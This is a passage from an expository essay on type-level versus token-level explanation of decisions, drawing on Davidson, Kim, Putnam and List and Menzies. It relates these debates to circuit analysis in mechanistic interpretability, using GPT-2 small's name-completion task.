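# Type-level and token-level explanation of decisions, and when neural circuits predict behaviour

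## What types, tokens and circuits are

A person's decision to order coffee instead of tea can be explained in more than one way. One way is to cite the person's mental state on that occasion, such as an intention to have coffee. Another is to cite a kind of brain activity that recurs across such decisions. Philosophers disagree about which explanation is better and whether the two compete. Neuroscientists have tested how well recordings of brain activity predict people's later choices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of artificial neural networks, now face a similar choice between explanations. They often explain what a network does by a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that together carry out a particular task.

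Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce drew in 1906. A type is a kind of thing that can occur many times. A token is one occurrence of it, at a particular place and time. *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman's current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if you count types and four if you count tokens, because "homework" occurs three times.

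Types can have properties that some or all of their tokens lack. Pain is common after surgery, for example, though no single pain is. The word "color" starts with a c, even when a child misspells it with a k. Liebesman uses such cases against philosophers who want to translate all talk about types into talk about tokens. They also matter for explaining decisions, because a pattern of brain activity can be typical of coffee orders yet absent from the particular order being explained.

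### Three uses of the words

Philosophers of mind use the words to classify events. Pain is a type of mental state, and the pain in somebody's shin this afternoon is a token of it. The intention to have coffee is also a type, which one person can have on many mornings and different people can share. In the brain, a recurring pattern of firing is a type, and a single burst of firing at 9:02 is a token. The claim "mental states are physical states" is therefore ambiguous, as Liebesman notes. It may mean that each type of mental state is one type of physical state, or only that each particular mental state is some physical state.

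Philosophers of causation also apply "type" and "token" to claims about causes. Glennan (2009), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, contrasts the general (type-level) claim that heating butter causes it to melt with the singular (token-level) claim that heating the butter in his kitchen one evening caused it to melt. For decisions, the general claim is "such intentions cause such acts" and the singular claim is "this intention caused this act".

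The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) sets out an old dispute about how the singular claims relate to the general ones. Some philosophers think general claims summarise singular ones. The summaries can be very loose, since people rightly say that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus although most mosquitoes do not. Hume and many after him held that singular claims depend on general ones, so a particular flash of lightning causes a particular clap of thunder because thunder regularly follows lightning. Ellery Eells took neither as basic. In his example, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever done it, so there are no singular facts for that general claim to summarise.

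These two uses are easy to confuse because a particular event can be part of a general explanation. Someone may accept that an intention was an unrepeatable event that happened at a particular time and still explain the act by a law about all such intentions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. An experimenter who switches off part of a network over many prompts learns the average effect, but that average does not determine what effect the same change would have had on a given prompt.

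"Token" has another meaning in work on language models. At first, people who worked on the computer processing of language followed Peirce. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) counts thirteen tokens in the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text.", including the full stop, but only eleven types, because "word" and the lower-case "a" each occur twice. Later, engineers began to cut text into pieces that are often smaller than words, because some neural language models need a vocabulary of fixed size. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the practice, these pieces came to be called "tokens". This can mislead a philosopher, because a model's vocabulary of "tokens" is a list of types in Peirce's sense. This report therefore uses "text token" for a word or word-piece that a language model processes, and "token" alone for a particular occurrence.

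Liebesman raises the possibility that the type-token distinction is several related distinctions rather than one. English speakers can naturally call pain a type of mental state, but they wouldn't say that "the" is a type of word.

### Two contrasts in one question

An explanation of a decision can be mental or neural, and it can also be particular or general. Suppose Ana orders coffee at two minutes past nine on a Tuesday when she could have had tea. If we compare her state of mind at that moment with a recurring kind of neural activity, we change both things at once, because the first is mental and particular while the second is neural and general. The comparison leaves out her particular neural activity at that moment and the general kind of mental state she was in, so the table below includes all four.

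| | Particular (token) | General (type) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Ana ordered coffee because of the intention to have coffee that she formed at 9:02 that Tuesday. | Ana ordered coffee because she intended to have it, and people who intend to have coffee generally order it when they can. |
| Neural | Ana ordered coffee because of one burst of firing in her brain at 9:02, which set the muscles of speech in motion. | Ana ordered coffee because her brain went into a pattern of activity that regularly leads to orders for coffee. |

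All four could be true together. But anyone who prefers Ana's intention at 9:02 to the recurring neural pattern has to say whether they object to the pattern because it is general or because it is neural. If the pattern leaves out whatever was peculiar to that Tuesday, so does the generalisation about people who intend to have coffee. If talk of firing neurons misses what Ana wanted, then describing the single burst at 9:02 misses it too.

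The particular column has a complication. Many philosophers hold that Ana's intention and some event in her brain are the same event. On that view, the two explanations in the column may name a single cause, and the remaining dispute is about which of its properties mattered. In *The Properties of Singular Causation*, Nanay (2009) asks which of a token event's many properties are the ones in virtue of which it causes its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight that drops into soft clay. Its shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, while its colour makes no difference. Much of the debate over mental causes is about whether being an intention is more like the paperweight's shape or its colour. One answer Nanay considers is that if intentions in general cause orders in virtue of some property,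 this intention did too. That answer is awkward for anyone who thinks singular causation is independent of general causation.

### Explaining a past decision and predicting a new one

Explaining a decision means saying why it happened. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes scientific explanation this way, and contrasts the search for explanations inside neural networks with the classical view of networks as black boxes that predict. Predicting a decision only requires stating it correctly in advance, and the ability to do this often, but not always, comes with the ability to explain the decision.

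Two standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation show how someone can explain an event that nobody could have predicted from the same information. A smoker reaching for his cigarettes knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. A golfer's shot hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. These actions caused the results, but it would be foolish to expect reaching for cigarettes to stain a carpet, or to aim at trees. Ana's choice could be similar. Perhaps she meant to order tea until the man ahead of her complained that his was cold. His complaint would explain why she ordered coffee on Tuesday, but it would do little to predict her order on Wednesday, when someone else will be in front of her.

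Prediction without explanation is at least as common. Suppose Ana brings a blue cup from home on days when she has already decided to buy coffee. A barista who has noticed this can predict her orders almost perfectly. But the cup does not make her order coffee, and if somebody hid it, she would order coffee anyway.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people then categorised the object. The rest carried information but had no demonstrated role in the response. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that values inside a language model may accurately predict whether it will refuse a request without causing the refusal, because something the network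 computed earlier may affect both.

Knowing a real cause doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. Someone who intends to raise their hand usually does, but in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation, a chunk of plaster falls from the ceiling and hits the person on the head first. So we test a prediction by checking whether it is right about new cases, however it was made, but we test a causal explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes with it.

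### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines such a model as one that takes in a string of text tokens and returns a probability distribution over the possible next tokens.

The network first turns each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. The sum then passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions, so the computation at the last word can depend on a name near the beginning. The feed-forward part, called the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately.

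Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output, and the resulting running sum is the residual stream, on which every later part can draw. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give the step for attention as follows. If $x_i$ is the state of the residual stream when it reaches layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is attention head number $j$ in that layer, then the heads change $x_i$ into

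$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each text token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

An activation is the number that a unit takes while the network processes one input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "neuron" for a single dimension of such a vector of activations. Neurons look like the natural things to cite in an explanation, but one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The survey imagines one that is sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and it would be hard to say what that neuron stands for. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. In the simplest case a direction is a weighted sum over several neurons,

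$$d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are activations and the researcher has to find the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the constant $b$. A layer can encode far more features than it has neurons, so long as only a few are active on any one input. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do. The price is that the weights are no part of the original network, and Hu and colleagues add that the features researchers recover are not the only way to decompose the same activity.

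The type-token distinction also applies to neural networks. Heads and neurons are permanent parts of the network, as regions are of a brain. The value a neuron takes on one run is a token. A feature is a type, since the same direction in activation space can be active on thousands of prompts.

A circuit is a subset of these components, and of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as the part of a graph responsible for the behaviour, where the nodes are parts of the computation, such as neurons and attention heads, and the edges are the interactions between them. Other researchers use features as the nodes. In either case, anyone with access to the network can inspect the parts, but the claim that a particular subset carries out the behaviour needs evidence. Most circuits describe what a network does over many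 prompts of one kind, so they belong in the same cell of the table as the recurring pattern in Ana's brain. Some methods instead trace a single output on a single prompt.

### A choice between two names

The counterpart of Ana's order is a prompt that Wang and colleagues used to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". A simple rule that gives this answer is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

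Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts of this form from fifteen templates, with names, places and objects drawn at random. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The average probability of the right name was 49%. The circuit the researchers propose for this behaviour contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

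The match with Ana is imperfect. The network's task has a correct answer, Mary, while Ana's choice between coffee and tea does not. The task is also very narrow, which is part of its appeal to researchers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the evidence for circuits is strongest in well-delimited tasks like this one. The mental row of the table also has no obvious counterpart, since we need not assume that GPT-2 small intends anything. The closest equivalent is a description of what the network represents at a given moment, such as that the name John has already occurred.

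The model is much easier to experiment on than Ana, though. Researchers can run the same prompt through the same network again with one attention head switched off and read the new probabilities for Mary and John, but they can't rerun Ana's decision at 9:02 on that Tuesday with one burst of firing removed.

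## Whether a mental state is a type of brain state

"Mental states are physical states" can be read in two ways. The stronger reading, type identity, is that each type of mental state, such as the intention to have coffee, is a recurring kind of brain activity. If that were true, the mental and neural generalisations about Ana would describe one kind of state in two vocabularies, and nobody would have to choose between them. The weaker reading, token identity, is only that each particular mental event is a physical event, so two intentions of the same type may be physical events of quite different types. To adapt an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, every payment is a physical event, but handing over a coin and tapping a card have almost nothing physical in common.

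### Sensations as brain processes

Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) defended the identity of consciousness with brain processes as a scientific hypothesis, comparable to the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Place argued that two expressions with unconnected meanings can describe one object. A man's table may be an old packing case, though nobody could discover this by thinking about the word "table". He was answering opponents who thought logic alone could rule out the identity because "pain" and "brain process" mean different things.

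Things can be correlated without being identical. The tides follow the moon's phases, for example, but are not the same thing as those phases. Place's test for identity was whether the scientific account directly explains the everyday observations. Moving charges in the air produce the light that makes people report a flash, so we say the lightning is the moving charges. To establish that consciousness is a brain process, a physiologist would have to use processes in people's brains to explain why they report the experiences they do.

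Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, added an argument from simplicity. If sensations merely accompanied brain processes, science would need extra laws to connect each sensation with a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart called such sensations "nomological danglers", a phrase he borrowed. He found both the danglers and their laws unbelievable, and admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith".

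Neither paper was about decisions. Smart's examples are after-images and aches. Place thought that wanting or intending something is a disposition to behave in certain ways, and he limited his hypothesis to sensations and mental images. So anyone who holds that an intention to have coffee is a type of brain state goes further than Place did.

Suppose the extension is right. Let $M$ be the intention to have coffee, $B$ the kind of brain activity with which it is identical, and $A$ an order for coffee. Then a person is in $M$ exactly when that person is in $B$:

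$$M \leftrightarrow B.$$

If people in $M$ generally do $A$ when they can, then so do people in $B$. A neuroscientist who could recognise $B$ in a recording could therefore use everything psychologists know about such intentions. The neural generalisation would have the same exceptions as the mental one, though, such as when falling plaster stops someone from doing $A$. And because the identity holds at a single moment, finding $B$ would only reveal an intention that Ana already has. To predict the intention before she forms it, we would need another law, linking earlier brain activity to $B$, which the identity does not supply.

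### One mental state in many kinds of body

The best-known objection to type identity comes from Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper *Psychological Predicates*. Kim (1992) quotes the argument in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, then disputes what most philosophers conclude from it.

1. If pain is a physical kind $P$, then it is a law that any creature is in pain exactly when it is in $P$.
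2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain.
3. No physical kind is present in all these creatures when they are in pain and impossible in every creature that cannot feel pain.
4. So pain is not a physical kind.

The physical state that constitutes a mental state on a given occasion is its realiser. Multiple realisation occurs when one type of mental state has physically different realisers. Putnam treated this as an empirical matter. He thought it very unlikely that evolution had given an octopus and a human the same physical-chemical state for pain. If they shared even one mental state without sharing its realiser, that would refute the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Later writers made multiple realisation a matter of definition. According to functionalists, a state is pain because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other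 mental states, whatever it is made of.

Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument from single mental states to psychology as a whole. On Kim's reading, the argument assumes that reducing psychology to physics requires matching every psychological kind with a physical kind, where a kind is something that figures in a science's laws. It also assumes that a list of dissimilar states joined by "or" is not a kind. If the intention to have coffee is realised by one neural state in Ana and a very different one in her brother, a generalisation about the intention covers both of them, but no law about a single neural kind does.

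A reductionist may answer by identifying pain with the whole list of states, one in humans, or another in reptiles, or a third in Martians. Jaworski observes in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move* that opponents of reduction are confident this answer fails, but that their arguments are often unsatisfactory. Putnam dismissed it in one sentence, saying that nobody had to take it seriously. Kim looked for a better reason to reject such lists, but the one he found also threatens the independence of psychology, which Fodor wanted to protect.

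### Pain and jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade, and all were green. Then we discover that every piece was jadeite. We now have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so we can no longer treat "Jade is green" as a well-confirmed law. Kim argues that observed cases support a law about unobserved ones only if the cases are similar in the right way, and that being listed together does not make them similar.

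Without this restriction, anyone could confirm almost anything. Observing green emeralds would confirm that every emerald or flamingo is green, which implies that all flamingos are green. The word "or" doesn't cause the problem, since we can describe emeralds as "African or non-African emeralds" and evidence about one group still supports conclusions about the other.

Kim then asks why pain should be any better off than jade. Write $N_h$, $N_r$ and $N_m$ for its realisers in humans, reptiles and Martians. If these are all the realisers there are, then

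$$\text{pain} \leftrightarrow N_h \lor N_r \lor N_m.$$

A creature is in pain exactly when it has one of the physical states on the list, so pain can figure in laws only if the list can. If the list can, Fodor has no reason to reject it as the physical counterpart of pain. Kim thinks it can't, and so concludes that there is no general science of pain. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This happens because of how human brains are wired, so the finding gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians with different wiring.

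This rests on a principle Kim calls causal inheritance. Under this principle, an instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of whatever realises it on that occasion. Kim says that anyone who denies this must accept causal powers that emerge at the mental level and that nothing physical can explain.

What survives is a set of narrower laws. For a species $S$, a law of the form

$$S \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow P)$$

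says that members of $S$ are in mental state $M$ exactly when they are in physical state $P$. A psychology of humans could then be reducible to human neurobiology, and a psychology of reptiles to theirs. People's brains differ too, and one person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists look for common mechanisms because they have good reason to think humans are alike enough. If they were wrong, he would restrict the law to a smaller group with the same physical structure, even if that group had very few members.

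That reply preserves the metaphysical claim but makes it less useful for prediction. A law that fits Ana's brain this month is still a reduction in Kim's sense, but a researcher can't use it to predict her brother's choices, or perhaps Ana's own next year. Researchers have to measure how much the neural patterns behind one type of choice vary.

Ned Block asked what all pains have in common if pain has a separate reduction in each species. A functionalist can answer that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and Kim claims the same answer is open to him. But he prefers to say that we have a single concept of pain which, like the concept of jade, picks out no single property in nature. *Emergence Unscathed*, a later reply to Kim, rejects his conclusion that multiple realisation disqualifies psychological kinds from science.

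The comparison with jade suits some generalisations better than others. If avoiding the cause of an injury is part of what makes a state pain, then Martians in pain avoid such causes whatever their physical makeup. But this definition does not imply that random shocks lead to anxiety. To expect that in Martians, we would need another reason, such as evidence that evolution had shaped their responses to danger much as it shaped ours. Most of the interesting generalisations in cognitive science also do not follow from definitions, so *Emergence Unscathed* is right that the stakes are high for the field.

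### How often multiple realisation happens

Kim granted that mental states have many realisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that some reductionists have more recently doubted even that. The usual examples of realisers range from mammal brains to programmed computers and extraterrestrials made of green slime, and only mammal brains are available for study.

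William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that philosophers had described mental states in less detail than brain states when comparing them. Someone who says that a human and an octopus are both hungry uses a very broad mental category, which ignores what each wants to eat and how it gets food. The same person then describes their brains in fine detail and finds them different. Much of the mismatch disappears when minds and brains are described in similar detail. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists apply results from one species to another, which would make little sense if brains did the same things in unrelated ways.

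Sungsu Kim has objected that similarities inherited from a common ancestor are weak evidence on whether a mental state is a type of brain state. A better test would compare species that evolved an ability independently, as bats and birds evolved flight. We can match the grain of mental and neural descriptions by dividing "the intention to have coffee" into narrower intentions until each fits one neural pattern, but each division leaves a law that covers fewer people and fewer occasions.

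In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard for multiple realisation, requiring two realisers to do the same job in relevantly different ways. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not meet it, because colour does not affect how they work. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap are a better example, since they catch mice by different means. Polger and Shapiro argue that surprisingly little of the evidence from brains meets this standard.

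Recovery from brain injury shows how demanding this standard for refuting type identity is. Suppose another region takes over part of a patient's speech. If the new region works in the same way as the old one, only the location has changed. If the patient now speaks differently, the two regions may not be doing quite the same job. The standard makes type identity harder to refute, but it doesn't establish any particular identity between an intention and a neural pattern.

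### Davidson's argument for token identity

In *Mental Events* (1970), Donald Davidson argued that each mental event is a physical event, even though no exact laws connect mental types with physical types. He derived this claim, called token identity, from three principles that seem to conflict.

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them.
2. Whenever one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers the two events under some description.
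3. No strict law links mental kinds with physical kinds, and none links mental kinds only with one another.
4. Suppose that a mental event $m$ causes a physical event $p$. A strict law must cover them, and it can only be a physical law.
5. An event that falls under a physical law has a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event.
6. So $m$ is a physical event.

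The argument applies to every mental event that causes or results from a physical one. Davidson called the position anomalous monism. It is monism because the events are all physical, and it is anomalous because they fall under no strict laws when we describe them as mental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, most earlier identity theorists thought they needed laws between mental and physical types before they could claim that a particular mental event was physical. Davidson used the absence of such laws as a premise in his argument.

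The principles are consistent because causation holds between events however we describe them, whereas a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. For example, the event Ana later told her sister about could have caused the event the barista remembers best, even though no science has laws about events described in those ways.

Davidson's reasons for denying strict laws between the mental and the physical begin with holism, the view that a belief or intention has its content only as part of a larger pattern. Suppose we try to define the belief that there is life on Mars without mental terms, as answering "yes" when asked whether there is. That answer shows the belief only in someone who understands English and meant the sound as an answer, and each repair to the definition brings in another mental condition. In the same way, Ana's walk to the counter shows that she intends to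 have coffee only if she believes that the counter sells it and she isn't going there to ask for directions.

Rationality comes in because we have to find people broadly consistent to attribute beliefs and intentions to them at all. Davidson compares this with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third:

$$L(x,y) \land L(y,z) \rightarrow L(x,z).$$

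If measurements seemed to violate this rule, we would suspect the measurements or the rods, because we could not make sense of length without it. Rationality plays a similar part in describing minds, but has no counterpart in physics. Scientists might propose pattern $B$ as an exact sign of the intention to have coffee. But if Ana were in $B$ and asked for tea, said she wanted tea and sent back the coffee she got by mistake, we would sooner give up the exact law than insist that she intended to have coffee.

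This is the most disputable part of the argument because it shows only that we use different standards to attribute intentions and brain states, and the two standards might still always agree. Davidson concedes that nothing he says on the point "deserves to be called a proof". He allows that some physical description might fit all and only the events of a mental type, but claims we would never have reason to trust such a match as an exact law. He also assumes, without defending it in the paper, that every cause falls under a strict law, and a reader who rejects that assumption need not accept the proof of identity.

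### What token identity predicts

If Davidson is right, Ana's decision at 9:02 was a physical event, and it has a physical description under which a law applies to it. We can know that this description exists without knowing what it is. Even if we knew it for this one decision and could explain the event by physics, we still wouldn't know what she will order on Wednesday, because we can't infer from the identity which other physical events would be decisions to have coffee.

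Davidson concludes that even a person who knew the entire physical history of the world, and knew that every mental event was physical, could not predict a single mental event described as mental from that knowledge alone. We would need a rule for classifying brain events as decisions to get from "these neurons will fire" to "Ana will decide to have coffee".

However, such a rule need not be strict. Davidson says that if a kind of mental event has usually accompanied a kind of physical event, we often have good reason to expect new cases to follow in roughly the same proportion. He calls such generalisations heteronomic when they can be made exact only by changing vocabulary. A brain recording that forecasts coffee orders nine times out of ten would therefore be consistent with his view. The forecast would depend on the observed regularity, and it would be just as accurate if token identity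 were false.

### Whether being an intention makes a difference

Ted Honderich raised a well-known objection in 1982. In his example, as with the paperweight in clay, two green French pears on a scale move the pointer because of their weight, not their colour or origin. If every strict law that covers Ana's intention is physical, then its being an intention seems as irrelevant to the order as the pears' greenness is to the pointer's movement. It would be true that her intention caused the order, but only in the way it is true that the green things moved the pointer.

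In *Thinking Causes* (1993) Davidson replied that causation relates events, and that it makes no sense to ask whether an event causes something as a mental event or as a physical one. He also appealed to supervenience, the thesis he had proposed in 1970 that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. If Ana had intended to have tea instead, something physical would have been different too, and that difference could have changed what she ordered. On his view, mental properties therefore make a difference to what events cause.

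Supervenience alone does not show that mental properties affect behaviour. The reading on an accurate fuel gauge can't change unless the fuel in the tank changes, yet the reading does not move the car. Davidson needs some further reason to think that intentions are unlike gauge readings. People who ask why Ana ordered coffee usually want to know which features of the situation mattered, so his first reply, that this question is confused, does not help them. Kim's exclusion argument raises a related difficulty for any view that keeps mental properties distinct from physical ones.

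### Doubts about token identity and about mechanisms

Some philosophers also reject token identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes an objection by de Pinedo. To identify a particular intention with a particular burst of neural firing, Davidson needs a test of sameness that favours neither the mental nor the physical description. He first proposed that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects, and later that they are the same if they occupy the same place and time. But he also holds that mental and physical concepts are subject to different standards, so de Pinedo asks where a neutral test could come from. The objection challenges how Davidson reaches token identity, but it does not show that intentions are non-physical, and it does not affect forecasts from brain recordings.

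A more recent criticism concerns mechanistic explanation. Neuroscientists often explain an ability by breaking it down into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the organised activity of the parts produces the ability. Many philosophers regard such explanations as compatible with an irreducible mind, because a whole system can have properties that its parts lack. *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* (Molina Marchese, 2026) argues instead that mechanists can explain a mental ability only by identifying it with a recurring type of mechanism, and that this commits them to type identity and so to the reduction of mind to brain states.

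Molina Marchese thinks brains fit that commitment poorly. One mechanism may contribute to many abilities, and several mechanisms may be able to support the same ability, so a brain can often keep working when a part fails. The memory of a grandmother's eightieth birthday party can remain the same memory while different mechanisms are active at different stages of storing and recalling it. If so, multiple realisation occurs within a single person, and Kim could not avoid it by restricting his laws to a species.

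A type of neural mechanism can explain decisions without being identical to a type of mental state. A neuroscientist may find a kind of activity that recurs in human brains and regularly leads to orders for coffee, and may even show by experiment that it produces them, without claiming that every intention to have coffee consists of that activity. Some people might order coffee through a different mechanism. The finding would still support predictions about people in whom the activity occurs, provided it keeps having the same effect in them.

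## Which level of description picks out the cause of an action

If a recurring kind of neural activity regularly leads to coffee orders, and so does the intention to have coffee, then Ana's order at 9:02 seems to have had two causes. The neuroscientist Sam Harris thinks only the neural cause is real. He wrote in 2012 that he had not consciously chosen coffee over tea, because events in his brain had made the choice for him. List and Menzies (2017) quote this passage in *My brain made me do it* and identify a version of Kim's exclusion argument behind it.

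### The exclusion argument

Kim aimed the argument at people who think mental states are distinct from physical states but still cause actions. List and Menzies add a premise about free will, which gives four premises and a conclusion.

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Whenever an effect has a cause, some physical condition at the time of that cause is sufficient for the effect.
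3. Mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination.
5. So no action is free.

Overdetermination occurs when, for example, two assassins happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment. Their shots are independent. Ana's intention supervenes on her brain state, so the two are not independent and the exception for overdetermination does not apply to her.

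Suppose her order was free. By premise 1, her intention $M$ caused it. By premise 2, some physical condition $P$ was sufficient for the order at the time she had the intention. $M$ and $P$ are distinct by premise 3, so premise 4 implies that $M$ was not a cause of the order, which contradicts the supposition. Only premise 1 concerns freedom, and the other three premises alone imply that intentions never cause actions.

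List and Menzies show that rejecting premise 2 does not defeat the argument, because we can replace that premise with the assumption that a cause is sufficient for its effect. If $M$ is sufficient for the order, then $P$ must be too, because $P$ cannot occur without $M$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation points out that the argument threatens every property with more than one physical realiser, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, since biologists and geologists plainly do find causes. Others reply that we still need to explain how such properties can cause anything when their realisers seem to produce all the effects.

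Kim responded by giving up premise 3 and identifying mental states with physical ones, species by species. List and Menzies think the evidence for multiple realisation is too strong for that, so they reject premise 4 instead.

### The boiling flask

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what a cause is. Kim thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, as one billiard ball pushes another. If Ana's brain state does all the pushing, there is none left for her intention to do. List and Menzies think of a cause as something that makes a difference. On their account, $C$ causes $E$ if and only if two conditionals are true:

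$$C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg E.$$

The positive conditional is that if $C$ were to occur, $E$ would occur. The negative conditional is that if $C$ were not to occur, $E$ would not occur. To evaluate either one, we take the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and consider those most like the actual situation, which philosophers call the closest worlds.

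A sufficient condition need not be a cause in this sense. Taking a contraceptive pill is trivially sufficient for a man not to become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without it either.

Suppose water boils in a closed flask and the glass breaks. The exact motion of all the molecules at that moment was sufficient for the break. But if a few molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have been boiling and the glass would still have broken, so the exact motion does not satisfy the negative conditional. The boiling satisfies both conditionals, because the flask would have stayed intact if the water had not boiled. The break therefore had a sufficient physical cause and a distinct difference-making cause at the same time, which premise 4 rules out. The example does not contradict premise 2, which requires only a sufficient condition.

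List and Menzies think the same is plausibly true of intentions. If the precise state of Ana's brain had been slightly different, she would still have intended to have coffee and would still have ordered it. Without that intention, she would not have ordered it. On this account, her intention, rather than the precise state of her brain, caused her to order coffee.

They also state exactly when this happens. Let $P$ be the realiser of $M$ on some occasion, and let $A$ be the action. Then $M$ is a difference-making cause of $A$ and $P$ is not, if and only if

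- $M$ and $A$ satisfy both conditionals, and
- $A$ occurs in some of the closest worlds without $P$ in which $M$ is still present.

The second condition makes the relation between $M$ and $A$ realisation-insensitive, since the action still occurs after a small change in how the intention is realised. The two conditions are sufficient for $M$ to pass both conditionals and $P$ to fail, because if the action still occurs in one of the closest worlds without $P$, the negative conditional for $P$ is false. They are also necessary. Suppose $M$ passes both conditionals and $P$ fails. Wherever $P$ occurs, $M$ does too, so $P$ passes the positive conditional and must fail the negative one. The action therefore occurs in some closest world without $P$. $M$ must be present in that world, because otherwise the world would be one of the closest without $M$, and the action doesn't occur in any of those.

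List and Menzies call this result downwards exclusion because the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one. They do not claim it always happens. In *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009), they had already argued that the truth of the exclusion principle is contingent. If the slightest change in Ana's brain would have made her order tea, then the precise state of her brain was also a difference-making cause.

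### Red, crimson and Woodward's weaker test

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a very similar test in 1992, which he called proportionality. *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, by Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, compares the two proposals using Yablo's best-known example. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a crimson triangle and pecks. If the triangle had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked. But if it had not been crimson, it might have been scarlet, and the pigeon would have pecked anyway. So the triangle's being red caused the peck, and its being crimson was too specific to be the cause. Its being coloured was too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle.

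Menzies and List, unlike Yablo, require an intervention, an idealised experimental change to the supposed cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri suspect that on Yablo's version a barometer reading might count as the cause of a storm, since without the low reading there would probably have been no storm. Requiring an intervention avoids this mistake, because holding the needle in place does not stop the storm.

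The idea of intervention comes from James Woodward's theory of causation, but Woodward's own test is weaker. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. By that standard, the triangle's being red and its being crimson both caused the peck, because painting it blue would remove both properties and prevent the peck. Likewise, any intervention that removed Ana's intention would also remove the brain state that realised it. If some such intervention would stop the order, then the intention and the brain state both caused it.

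Marras and Yli-Vakkuri prefer Woodward's test. Under that test, the order has two causes at two levels and neither excludes the other, so premise 4 is still false. List and Menzies's claim that the brain state was not a cause is also false under that test.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri keep proportionality as a requirement on explanations. A causal claim such as "the cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" can be true and explain nothing. A good explanation describes how the effect would change under different interventions, ideally as a function $Y = F(X)$. Listing the positions of all the molecules in a gas does little to explain its pressure, partly because nobody would try to change the pressure by moving molecules one at a time.

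Which side is right about the word "cause" matters little for explaining decisions. Both can agree about what Ana would have ordered under each change to her brain, and both can prefer to explain her order by her intention if changing the neural details that realised the intention would not have changed what she ordered.

### An intention with four realisers

Suppose Ana's intention to have coffee has four possible realisers, $r_1$ to $r_4$. On mornings when she has the intention, they occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that she orders coffee, given the intention, is

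$$\Pr(\text{coffee} \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \Pr(r_i \mid M)\,\Pr(\text{coffee} \mid r_i).$$

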